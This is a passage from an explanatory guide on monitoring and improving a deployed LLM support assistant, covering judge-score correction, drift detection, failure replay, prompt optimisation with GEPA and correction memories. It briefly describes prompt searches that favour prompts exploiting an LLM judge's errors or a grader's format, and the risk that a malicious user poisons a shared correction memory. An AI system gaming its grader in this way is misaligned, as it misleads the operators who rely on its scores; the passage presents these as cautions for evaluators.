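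To handle criteria drift, the invoicing company could grade about 40 conversations as a trial and revise the rubric before grading the real sample. If it changes the rubric later, it should regrade part of an earlier month's sample under the new version. Otherwise, lower scores caused by a stricter rubric will look like a decline in the assistant's performance.

### Correcting the score from an LLM judge

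People can grade a few hundred conversations a month, whereas an LLM judge can grade all 50,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's score with a formula that two researchers published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs four quantities:

- θ is the true share of acceptable answers, as people would grade them.
- p is the share of answers that the judge passes, which is its raw score.
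- q₁, the sensitivity, is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes.
- q₀, the specificity, is the share of unacceptable answers that the judge fails.

The judge passes a fraction q₁ of the acceptable answers and, by mistake, a fraction 1 − q₀ of the unacceptable ones. Its raw score is therefore

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

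The formula works only if q₀ + q₁ is greater than 1, meaning that the judge is better than guessing.

Take a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. If its raw score is 80%, the true rate is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 83%. If the raw score then drops to 60%, the true rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. The counts per 1,000 answers show why:

| | Acceptable answers passed | Unacceptable answers passed | Raw score | True rate |
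|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 750 of 833 | 50 of 167 | 80% | 83% |
| After | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 60% | 50% |

Quality fell by 33 points but the raw score fell by only 20, because the judge wrongly passed many of the additional bad answers. Each point of real change moves this judge's raw score by q₀ + q₁ − 1, or 0.6 points. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. An assistant with a true rate of 90% would get a raw score of 84%.

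To estimate q₁ and q₀, the company runs the judge on answers that people have already graded, called the calibration set. It can use the 400 conversations from the monthly sample, but only 40 of them are unacceptable, so the estimate of q₀ would have a margin of error of about ±14 points. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a few answers of each kind first and then working out the best split between acceptable and unacceptable answers. For this judge and a raw score of 80%, their rule would divide 200 calibration answers into about 140 acceptable and 60 unacceptable. The company must not add unacceptable answers by choosing from those the judge rejected, since this would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

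### How many human grades the correction needs

Lee and colleagues give an example with the same q₁ and q₀ in which about 200 calibration answers produce an interval less than 10 points wide. Their example is favourable because it assumes a raw score of 30%, which for this judge means that almost no answer is acceptable. The interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero. In the two cases worked above, their variance formula gives an interval of about ±9 points with 200 calibration answers, split evenly, and reaching ±5 points would take about 600.

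A company with 200 human grades could also ignore the judge and report the result from the grades alone. At a true rate of 50%, this gives ±7 points, narrower than the ±9 from the correction. The correction narrows the interval only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge is equally good at recognising acceptable and unacceptable answers, Lee and colleagues' condition requires it to be right at least 85% of the time when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% of the time when the true rate is 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although the stronger ones came closer and newer models may do better. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1-mini did meet it.

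Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same human grades more efficiently. It starts from the judge's raw score and adds the average difference between the human's grade and the judge's grade on the calibration set. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average instead and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's scores on the large set and on the calibration set:

θ̂ = (human average) + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the calibration set).

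The weight λ makes the interval as short as possible. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, which leaves roughly the human average.

The next table applies the two teams' variance formulas to the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. It assumes 400 randomly chosen human grades and enough judged conversations that they add no further error.

| Method | True rate 90% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±2.9 points | ±4.9 points |
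| Correction formula | ±5.2 | ±6.3 |
| PPI | ±3.3 | ±4.3 |
| PPI++ | ±2.6 | ±3.9 |

At the invoicing company's 90%, even PPI++ saves only a third of a point. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the correction formula always has at least as much variance as PPI when there are many grades. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human votes for only 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Those from the correction formula were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide.

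### Reusing old grades

The correction formula is more accurate than PPI when the company reuses an old calibration set. Suppose the company graded that set when the true rate was 83% and the judge's raw score was 80%, so PPI adds about 3 points. If the true rate later falls to 50%, the judge's raw score is 60% and PPI gives 63%. The correction formula still gives 50%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the calibration set, not the share of acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations.

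The judge's error rates can change too, especially if a different model writes the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges grade two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, so applying the correction formula with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other. The 95% intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. PPI++ with separate grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

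When a provider replaces the model behind the support assistant, the company should therefore have people grade some of the new model's answers before trusting the judge's score. Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model, with an interval, as a warning sign. In the biology test, this value was about 0.1 to 0.2 for Gemma's answers and 0.4 to 0.5 for Qwen's.

For the monthly figure, the company would do best to have people grade a new random sample each time, then either use PPI++ or report the human grades alone. The judge is more useful between samples, when the company has no new human grades but wants to notice a sudden drop.

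### Detecting a change

A control chart is a graph of a repeated measurement, with limits that the measurement should rarely cross. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating a deployed model like a factory process. The company computes a statistic W_t from the scores up to time t and raises an alarm the first time W_t exceeds a threshold b. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays real ones.

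The support assistant has about 1,670 conversations a day, and the judge can grade all of them. At a true rate of 90%, the judge's raw score averages 84%, with a daily standard deviation of about 0.9 points from chance alone. A lower limit three standard deviations below that average would be 81.3%, and the score would fall below it by chance about once every two years.

If the true rate falls to 88%, the average raw score falls to 82.8%, which is still above the limit. A bad day would eventually trigger the alarm, but this would take 19 days on average. A cumulative sum notices small, lasting drops sooner. If z_t is the day's raw score in percent, the company calculates

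C_t = max( 0, C_{t−1} + (84 − z_t) − 0.6 )

and raises an alarm when C_t passes about 3.3. The 0.6 is half the drop that it wants to catch. On an ordinary day the sum tends to shrink towards zero, but after the fall to 88% it grows by an average of 0.6 a day. The alarm then comes after about six days, with the same rate of false alarms.

Real scores vary more than this calculation predicts. Monday's users may ask harder questions than Sunday's, and one outage can affect hundreds of conversations. Xie stresses that interactions with a deployed model depend on one another. The company should therefore base its limits on the variation it has seen over several normal weeks.

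### Finding out what changed

An alarm doesn't reveal its cause. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes a provider's unannounced update from a change in what users ask, and warns that monitoring software errors catches neither. The company can separate the possible causes by keeping some parts of the application the same while the others vary:

| What the company runs each day | What stays the same | Likely cause if only this and the rows below get worse |
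|---|---|---|
| The judge on stored answers | Requests and answers | The judge changed |
| Fixed requests with a stored prompt and stored articles | Everything except the model | The provider changed the model |
| Fixed requests with the current prompt and articles | Requests | The company's own edit |
| The judge on live conversations | Nothing | Users are asking different things |

The first row matters because the judge is usually a rented model as well, and its provider may replace it.

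A change in users can lower the score even if no answer gets worse. Suppose 10% of questions concern exports and the assistant answers 60% of them acceptably, compared with 93.3% of other questions. The overall rate is 90%. If exports grow to 20% of questions at the end of the tax year, the overall rate falls to 86.7%. If the company recalculates the rate using each topic's old share, it gets 90% again and can see that the drop reflects a long-standing problem with exports rather than a new fault.

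For the fixed requests, the company should compare each answer with the previous answer to the same request. Suppose that of 200 requests, 12 change from pass to fail and 3 change from fail to pass. If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence from a single test, but a company that runs the test every day would get about one such false alarm a month, so it should run the requests again before acting.

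*AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running such tests continuously as well as before each release, because a provider's unannounced update can make answers slightly worse without causing an error. The fixed requests eventually stop resembling what users ask, so the company should add new ones periodically and keep the old ones for comparison.

A much cheaper test can detect that a model has changed, though not whether it has become worse. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average several sets from before a suspected change and several from after it, then compare the averages. They then shuffle the sets between the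 two groups many times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large.

In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for repeatedly running a set of 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes.

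The test can't identify the cause, which might be new weights, different hardware or an altered system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also lists quantization, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. Many companies can't use the method, because only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities. The invoicing company could use the test to decide when to run its fixed requests and grade new answers.

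### What NIST found lacking

Few of these steps have an agreed standard. Rao and colleagues held three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for a report on monitoring, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. Some also complained that their field ignores the uncertainty in its measurements.

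Companies often have no reliable human grades to compare a model's answers with, because the grades are late, expensive or missing. Participants asked how to set a baseline and how far a score should fall before someone acts. They found it hard to detect gradual decline and to follow performance over long periods, and some had no plan for responding to an alarm. They also disagreed about how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

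This is harder when logs are spread across several systems that don't share a format. Participants expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys, the same bias that distorts votes. Human review costs more as the number of users grows, and many organisations struggle to hire people who can do it.

Rao and colleagues collected these views but didn't measure how common each problem is, and many participants came because they already worked on monitoring. The findings are good evidence that experienced people lack settled methods, but not of what a typical company does. Companies with less expertise seem unlikely to do better, though.

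### Harms that grading misses

A sample of 400 conversations can miss a rare harm. If the specialists find no dangerous answers, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 in 400, or 0.75%, so up to 375 of the month's 50,000 conversations could still contain one. The company can have a judge screen all 50,000 for rare harms, but only for harms that somebody has thought of and described to the judge.

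Some harms don't show in the conversation. Suppose the assistant tells a user to apply the wrong tax rate to invoices. The user is pleased with the quick answer and upvotes it. The specialists, who know the program but not every country's tax rules, pass it too, and kappa is high because they agree. The user's customers pay too much, and they never see the conversation. The company might find the error in its records of corrected invoices, but not by grading more conversations in the same way.

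Other harms appear only when someone compares many conversations. Suppose the assistant used to recommend the expensive subscription to 30% of customers who asked for advice and now recommends it to 36%. Each recommendation may look reasonable to the customer and to a grader. The extra cost falls on 60 of every 1,000 people who ask, and nobody can identify them. Rao and colleagues found the same difficulty in incident reporting, where a harm can affect thousands of people without being visible in any single case. To detect the change, the company would have to count recommendations over time, so someone must first suspect a problem.

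## Adjusting the application while the model stays fixed

The invoicing company knows from the monthly sample that about 10% of its assistant's conversations fail, but not why. An outdated help article, a vague instruction, a broken tool and a model that can't do the task can all produce the same wrong answer. Each needs a different repair, so the company should look for the cause before it edits anything.

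### Reading the failures

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend that someone who knows the subject read records of conversations and write free-form notes on what went wrong. This person should start with the first error in each record, because an early mistake often causes the later ones, then group the notes into types of failure and count each type. An AI agent can search for similar cases, but only after the person has annotated at least 30 records unaided. The review is finished when new records reveal no new types of failure, and they suggest a varied pool of about 100 records.

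Reading a transcript produces only a guess about what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. One study they cite found that failures to check work, a common diagnosis, are also frequent in successful runs.

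Careful readers also disagree about which step caused a failure. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 failed runs of AI agents in which earlier annotators had marked the decisive mistake. They considered 14 of the labels uncertain, and in seven of those runs they found no clear error at the marked step.

### Replaying a failure with one part replaced

A better test is to change one thing and run the conversation again. DoVer automates this for multi-agent systems. A language model guesses which step went wrong, edits the message or plan at that point, and restarts the system from there, keeping the earlier steps unchanged. The guess has some support if the failure disappears, but it was wrong if the system carries out the edit and still fails.

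The method rescued 18% and 28% of failed attempts on two sets of tasks, and 49% on a third set with different agent software. It confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the guesses and left the others undecided. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so a failure may not have a single cause.

For each failed conversation, the invoicing company could proceed as follows:

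1. Run it again several times with nothing changed.
2. Supply the correct help article and leave everything else as it was.
3. Restore the original articles and add an instruction that addresses the fault.
4. Remove that instruction and replace the tool's result with the right one.
5. Restore everything and send the same input to a stronger model.

The unchanged runs matter because a model's answers vary. If a failure recurs in only 60% of unchanged runs, a single success after an edit is weak evidence that the edit worked, since it would happen 40% of the time without the edit. Five successes in a row would happen only about 1% of the time if the edit had no effect.

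Replaying runs without changing the application can also expose a faulty replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an automated task whose tools failed at random, then restored copies of each. With a 20% tool failure rate, the copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases. The saved files lacked the current position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. The invoicing company would make a similar mistake if it replayed a conversation from March with today's help articles.

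### One hundred failures sorted by cause

Suppose the company replays the 40 unacceptable conversations in its random sample and 60 other failures that users complained about, for a total of 100. All the counts below are invented.

| Change that repaired the answer | Cause | Failures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct article supplied | Missing document | 42 | Update the articles or the search |
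| Instruction added | Unclear instructions | 27 | Edit the prompt |
| Tool result corrected | Tool error | 13 | Repair the tool or its description |
| Stronger model only | Model limit | 10 | Change models, add a tool, train, or pass the question to a person |
| None of these | Unknown | 8 | Read again |

Some of the 42 failures in the top row would also have passed with a stronger model, which might have detected that the article was old and prompted the user to specify which version they had. The company assigns each failure to the cheapest lasting change, and replacing an article costs less than paying for a stronger model on every answer.

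The company should use only the 40 randomly sampled failures to estimate how common each cause is. The 60 complaints over-represent faults that users notice, but they are still useful for finding faults that a small random sample would miss.

### Repairing documents and tools

"Missing document" covers several faults. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates cases where the search misses the right source from cases where it finds the source but the useful passage doesn't reach the final prompt. Suppose that, of the company's 42 failures, 25 happened because no current article existed, 12 because the search missed the article, and 5 because the software cut the article short to save space. Writing new articles would help with only the first 25.

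Retrieving more passages could help with the other 17, but retrieving too many can lower answer quality. In the same analysis, retrieving more text made the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but answer quality peaked at a moderate amount of text and then fell. The model still has to pick the right passage out of the extra text.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether a prompt's context is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The check doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy on 115 difficult examples. Models at the time still answered some questions wrongly when the context was sufficient, and when it was insufficient, they tended to answer wrongly instead of declining. But they also answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient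 context, so missing information isn't necessarily the cause of a wrong answer.

This check would not catch the old export menu, because the definition allows the context to contain a wrong answer and the outdated article answers the export question completely. To find this kind of error, somebody has to compare the articles with the current program.

The team should also replace an old article rather than add a correction beside it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested systems that process documents in advance and reuse the results. Unless the stored results were rebuilt, these systems repeated stale facts on most test items, even when the prompt contained the correction. Corrections worked much better when they named the question they answered, such as "How to export last year's invoices: use the Reports page."

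Fixing tool errors often takes ordinary programming. If the order lookup returns an empty result when the database is down, the assistant may tell a customer that the order doesn't exist. An engineer can make the tool return "service unavailable, try again" instead. Sometimes the tool works but its description is misleading, and the model searches by invoice number when the tool requires a customer number. The description is part of the prompt, so rewriting it is enough to fix the error.

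### Editing the prompt by hand

Most people start with the prompt because they can change it in a minute. But a rule written for one complaint can spoil answers that were fine. A rule demanding short answers, for example, would satisfy a user who complained about a long one but cut needed steps from other replies.

*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (Koh, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this danger by comparing failures with successes. The software finds a group of similar questions with many failures, and a language model compares these failures with successes from the same group before writing a new instruction. The researchers tried this on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from more than one article. In the selected group, the failures were mostly overlong answers and the successes were short, so the language model wrote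 an instruction to give only the exact short answer.

Accuracy on 500 unseen questions rose from 51.4% to 60.4%, with 54 answers fixed and 9 broken. An instruction written from the failures alone fixed 35 answers and broke 19. Koh and colleagues then tried a second edit for answers that had become too terse, but rejected it because it fixed 7 answers and broke 36 on the 500 questions they used to approve edits.

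A person can work the same way. For the complaint about length, the company would collect export answers that users found too long and long answers that users needed. The useful rule is probably to give only the steps for the user's version and explain each step only if the user asks. The editor would then run the new prompt on both groups and record each rule's date and the failures that led to it, so that a later editor can tell whether the rule is still needed.

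### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

GEPA, the prompt-improvement method that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, automates much of this work. Suppose the support assistant uses two prompts, one that turns the user's question into a search query and one that writes the answer. The company divides its graded conversations into a feedback set and a validation set, scores the starting pair of prompts on every validation case, and begins a pool of candidates with that pair. GEPA then repeats these steps:

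1. It chooses a candidate from the pool and one of that candidate's prompts, taking the prompts in turn.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set and collects each answer's score, any written feedback and a record of the intermediate steps.
3. A language model reads the current prompt with these results and rewrites it.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it if the average score has not improved.
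5. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

The choice of candidate in step 1 gives the method the second half of its name, Genetic-Pareto. Always improving the best candidate tends to get stuck on one approach. GEPA instead keeps every candidate that has the best score on at least one validation case, unless another candidate does at least as well on every case and better on some. Here is an invented example with four cases:

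| Candidate | Exports | Refunds | Tax codes | Login | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every case and better on exports. A is best or tied for best on three cases and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has a lower average, but it includes a lesson about tax codes that A lacks.

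On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always choosing the best candidate raised it by 6.1. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2. GEPA also outperformed a form of reinforcement learning on average, using far fewer runs.

The rewritten prompts can be long and specific. For one step of question answering, the starting prompt was a one-sentence instruction to write a search query. GEPA rewrote it as detailed instructions, with examples, for writing a query to find facts missing from the first search. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the new query should name the region.

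A specialist's grade applies to an old answer, but GEPA keeps producing new ones that nobody has graded. The specialist's comment can guide the rewriting in step 3, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest, but steps 4 and 5 need a score for each new answer. The company therefore needs an LLM judge, perhaps with the specialist's comment as its marking scheme. The search will then favour prompts that score well because of the judge's errors, as well as prompts that help users.

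### Later work on prompt rewriting

GEPA needed about 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task with Qwen3 8B, most of them for validation. It also makes one proposal at a time, so a search can take hours. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) speeds up the search by extending several candidates at once. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts full validations from 30 to 20, and its variants scored best on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset.

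Researchers disagree about whether the rewriting model should see successes as well as failures. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing what to show the model, using a similar search on five datasets. Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points. This seems to contradict Koh and colleagues, but most of that average comes from a 33.7-point gain on one mathematics dataset. On the other four datasets, showing only failures gained an average of 1.5 points, while a balanced mix of failures and successes gained 2.3. Both papers ran each search only once per setting, so these small differences may be due to chance. The invoicing company would do better to count the answers that each edit fixes and breaks than to rely on either approach.

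Some of the gains come from learning the format the grader requires. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer and to use a specific notation, which turned near misses into exact matches and cut the average response time by 30%. Customers would benefit from faster replies, but not from notation that only the grader requires.

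### Why the reported gain is too high

Any search that keeps the best-scoring prompt partly selects for luck. Suppose each of 16 prompts produces acceptable answers 80% of the time, and the company tests each on its own random set of 16 conversations. The highest score will average about 95%. With 256 conversations per prompt, it will average about 84%. Testing every prompt on the same conversations reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

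In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this in GEPA by scoring its chosen prompts on 600 questions that the search never used. The TREC task is to sort questions by type, and the Banking77 task is to sort bank customers' requests.

| Task | Gain reported with 16 validation items | Gain on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
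| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |

With 256 validation items, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. The larger set made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not lead to detectably better prompts, even when the search ran longer. A company with few graded conversations can therefore still use GEPA, as long as it ignores the reported score.

In simpler loops where a model kept rewriting its own instructions, Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they replaced. This is a reason to stop early, especially if the company starts from a prompt that people have already improved.

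Hu and Tang's remedy is to set aside 64 items, never use them for selection, and score only the starting and final prompts on them. This removed the average overstatement in their experiments, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. The invoicing company could set aside 64 of its 400 graded conversations, but it would need to set aside several hundred to confirm a gain of two or three points.

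Hand editing has the same problem. An editor who tries six wordings on the ten complaints that prompted the change, and keeps the one that fixes the most, is running a small search with a very small validation set.

### A memory of corrections

Adding every correction to the system prompt would soon make it unmanageable, so some applications keep corrections in a memory instead. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes systems from 2022 that saved users' corrections and retrieved them for later questions without retraining the model.

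Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes a commercial version. The company, which sells data and AI software, built it into a product that answers questions about a customer's documents. In its example, someone asks how to get the week number from a date, and the assistant recommends a function that works in several database systems. An expert comments that answers should work in PostgreSQL, which lacks the function. When another user later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the assistant searches for PostgreSQL instructions and uses them in its answer.

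Databricks tested the product on questions about its own documentation. After 32 comments, the share of answers that met experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on questions the system had not seen. A separate score for how completely the answers matched reference answers rose by 12 percentage points. Databricks reports clear gains after only four comments.

The result deserves some caution because Databricks sells the product, ran the test itself and used LLM judges to grade it. Its researchers wrote the comments from a predefined list of expectations, and one of the judges scored the answers against that same list. The test therefore shows that the system can apply a stated expectation to new questions, but comments from busy experts, who contradict each other and leave things out, might work less well. The competing systems received no comments and might have done much better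 with the same 32 comments pasted into their prompts.

Databricks identifies two problems that any such memory must solve. One is scoping, or deciding which later questions a correction applies to. The PostgreSQL comment should affect the answer to a question about SQL dates but not to one about which charting library to use. The product stores all the comments and retrieves those relevant to each new question.

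The other problem is assignment, or deciding which part of the application should change. If the PostgreSQL comment reached only the part that writes answers, the search might still return pages about other databases. The product therefore passes relevant comments to both the part that writes the search query and the part that writes the answer. For the invoicing company, a comment that "the old export menu is gone" should also reach whoever maintains the articles.

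### Whose correction is it?

A correction from one customer may be wrong for the next. Keeping a separate memory for each user avoids this problem. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called PAHF, which uses feedback at two points. If a request is ambiguous and the memory holds nothing relevant, the agent asks before it acts. If the user corrects the result afterwards, the agent updates the memory.

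To store a correction, a language model first checks whether the message contains a lasting preference, so that "thank you" doesn't become a note. If it does, the model writes a short summary of the preference. The software compares this summary with the user's existing notes by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a note is similar enough, the model merges the summary into it; otherwise the software adds the summary as a new note. When the next request arrives, the software uses the same comparison to find relevant notes.

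The researchers tested PAHF on 40 simulated users who asked a household robot for things such as their favourite drink. The agent first learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and retested it.

| Agent | Success with original preferences | Success with changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
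| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the user's preferences changed, the agent that only asked questions in advance performed worse than an agent with no memory. Its old notes left no ambiguity about what the user wanted, so it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated preferences. Stale notes are not always this harmful. In a shopping test, the same agent did better after the change than the one without memory, though still much worse than the agents that accepted corrections.

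The users were language models or simple programs that reliably reported errors. Real users often leave without reporting an error, and the memory then stays wrong.

A support assistant probably needs both memory for individual customers and memory shared across all of them. It can store "show amounts in euros" for one customer without much risk. But staff need to approve a note that applies to everyone, since one mistaken or malicious user could otherwise change the answers that all customers receive. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, the systems adopted false updates nearly as readily as true ones when the false updates named the question.

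### Picking the best of several answers

The company can also have the model write several answers to each question and show the user the one that a reward model scores highest. How much this helps depends on why the answers fail.

Suppose the assistant answers 90% of questions acceptably. If every attempt at every question independently had a 10% chance of failing, four attempts would almost always include a good answer. But suppose instead that 8% of questions fail every time because the right article is missing, and attempts at the rest succeed 97.8% of the time. The average is still 90%, but four attempts with a perfect scorer would raise it only to about 92%, because four answers based on the same outdated article all describe the same old menu. The unchanged replays show how much extra attempts could help, since a failure that recurs every time won't disappear with more of them.

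The scorer's accuracy matters too. If each answer to a harder type of question has a 60% chance of being acceptable, then with two answers, both are acceptable 36% of the time and exactly one is acceptable 48% of the time. A scorer that picks the acceptable answer in three out of four of these mixed pairs gives a success rate of 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.48, or 72%, compared with 84% for a perfect scorer and 60% for picking at random. Drawing many more answers also increases the risk of selecting one that the reward model overrates.

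A reward model's score can also help when none of the answers is good. If the highest score is below a threshold, the assistant can ask the user a question or pass the conversation to a person.

### Filtering the finished answer

An output filter checks an answer before the user sees it, and can block it, request another attempt or send the conversation to staff. Ordinary code can do some of these checks. For example, it could compare every menu name in an answer with a list of the current menus, which would have caught the export error. Checks that require judgment, such as whether the assistant has promised a refund, need a trained classifier or an LLM judge.

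When a fault is rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 250 of the month's 50,000 conversations contain an unauthorised promise of a refund, and the filter catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It catches 225 bad conversations and flags 995 good ones, so only 18% of its alarms are correct. Blocking every flagged answer would annoy many more users than it protected. Regenerating the answer is a better first response because it does little harm when the alarm is false.

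Filters can also stop the assistant from answering when it probably doesn't know. Joren and colleagues trained a small model to predict errors from two signals, the main model's confidence and whether the context was sufficient. The system declined the riskier questions, which raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2–10%. A company using this method has to decide how many correct answers it is willing to withhold for greater accuracy.

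### Abilities the model lacks

Ten of the invented failures were fixed only by switching to a stronger model. Better instructions can help a model use what it has learned, but they can't supply much that it hasn't. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions without supporting documents, Zhou and Cheng found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.7 points across their nine kinds of prompt search. Several of the same searches produced large gains in mathematics, apparently because the model could already do more than its first prompt brought out.

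Adding a tool sometimes removes the limit. If the assistant makes mistakes adding up tax on forty invoice lines, a calculator function will do the sum reliably. No simple tool can follow a long, confused complaint about three overlapping subscriptions, so the company would have to rent a stronger model, train one or give these conversations to people.

### Prompts with too many rules

A prompt that gains a rule after every complaint eventually has more rules than the model can follow. Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as required words and paragraph counts. By 80 rules, none of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, produced an answer that satisfied all of them, however the rules were laid out. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) used even simpler rules, each replacing one word with another, and found that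 the older GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 at 95% accuracy.

The number of rules alone explains some of this decline. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 80 only 45% of the time. At 95% per rule, it will follow all 80 less than 2% of the time. A support prompt is usually easier than these tests because most of its rules don't apply to any given question, but its rules are also more likely to conflict. For example, "use the fewest steps" and "always explain why each step is needed" may come from two reasonable complaints made six months apart, and the prompt doesn't indicate which one matters more to the company.

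The company can merge rules, state which rule takes priority, and move those that concern a single topic into retrieved notes. It can also remove one rule at a time and rerun the inputs that produced the failures behind that rule. If the answers remain acceptable, the rule was probably unnecessary.

### The cost of every request

Steering adds a cost to every answer. If the company adds 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) to its prompt and the assistant writes four answers per conversation, 50,000 conversations a month use an extra 200 million tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that costs $600 a month, though providers often charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next. Writing four candidates for each answer roughly quadruples the cost of output and adds the cost of scoring them.

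Worked examples make prompts especially long. GEPA's prompts, which consist mainly of instructions, were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2, a competing method that can add examples. A good edit can even save money. In the mathematics test, the new prompt did so by stopping the model from writing unnecessary explanations.

### Corrections that go stale

A correction can become outdated. The note "the old export menu no longer exists" helps until the company brings the menu back under the same name. The assistant will then deny that a working feature exists. Each shared note therefore needs a date, an owner and a link to the feature it describes, so whoever changes the feature knows which notes to review. Notes about temporary faults should expire automatically.

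The company should also review its prompts when the provider replaces the model. Prompts can still help after such a change. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts for Qwen3 8B and found that they raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But an instruction to be brief, written for a wordy model, may make a terser one leave out steps. Replaying the old failures with and without each instruction takes a few hours of computer time and shows which instructions the company can delete.

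## Testing a change before and after release

An edit that repairs one complaint can break other answers, so the invoicing company should test each change before all its customers receive it. The procedure is the same for a new prompt and for new weights because both produce a new version whose answers the company can compare with the old one's. Meta's *A/B testing Llama in production* recommends live tests for new prompts, stronger models and fine-tuned models alike. Suppose the company has rewritten its prompt, hoping to cut unacceptable conversations from 10% to 8%. It would then:

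1. replay saved requests through both versions;
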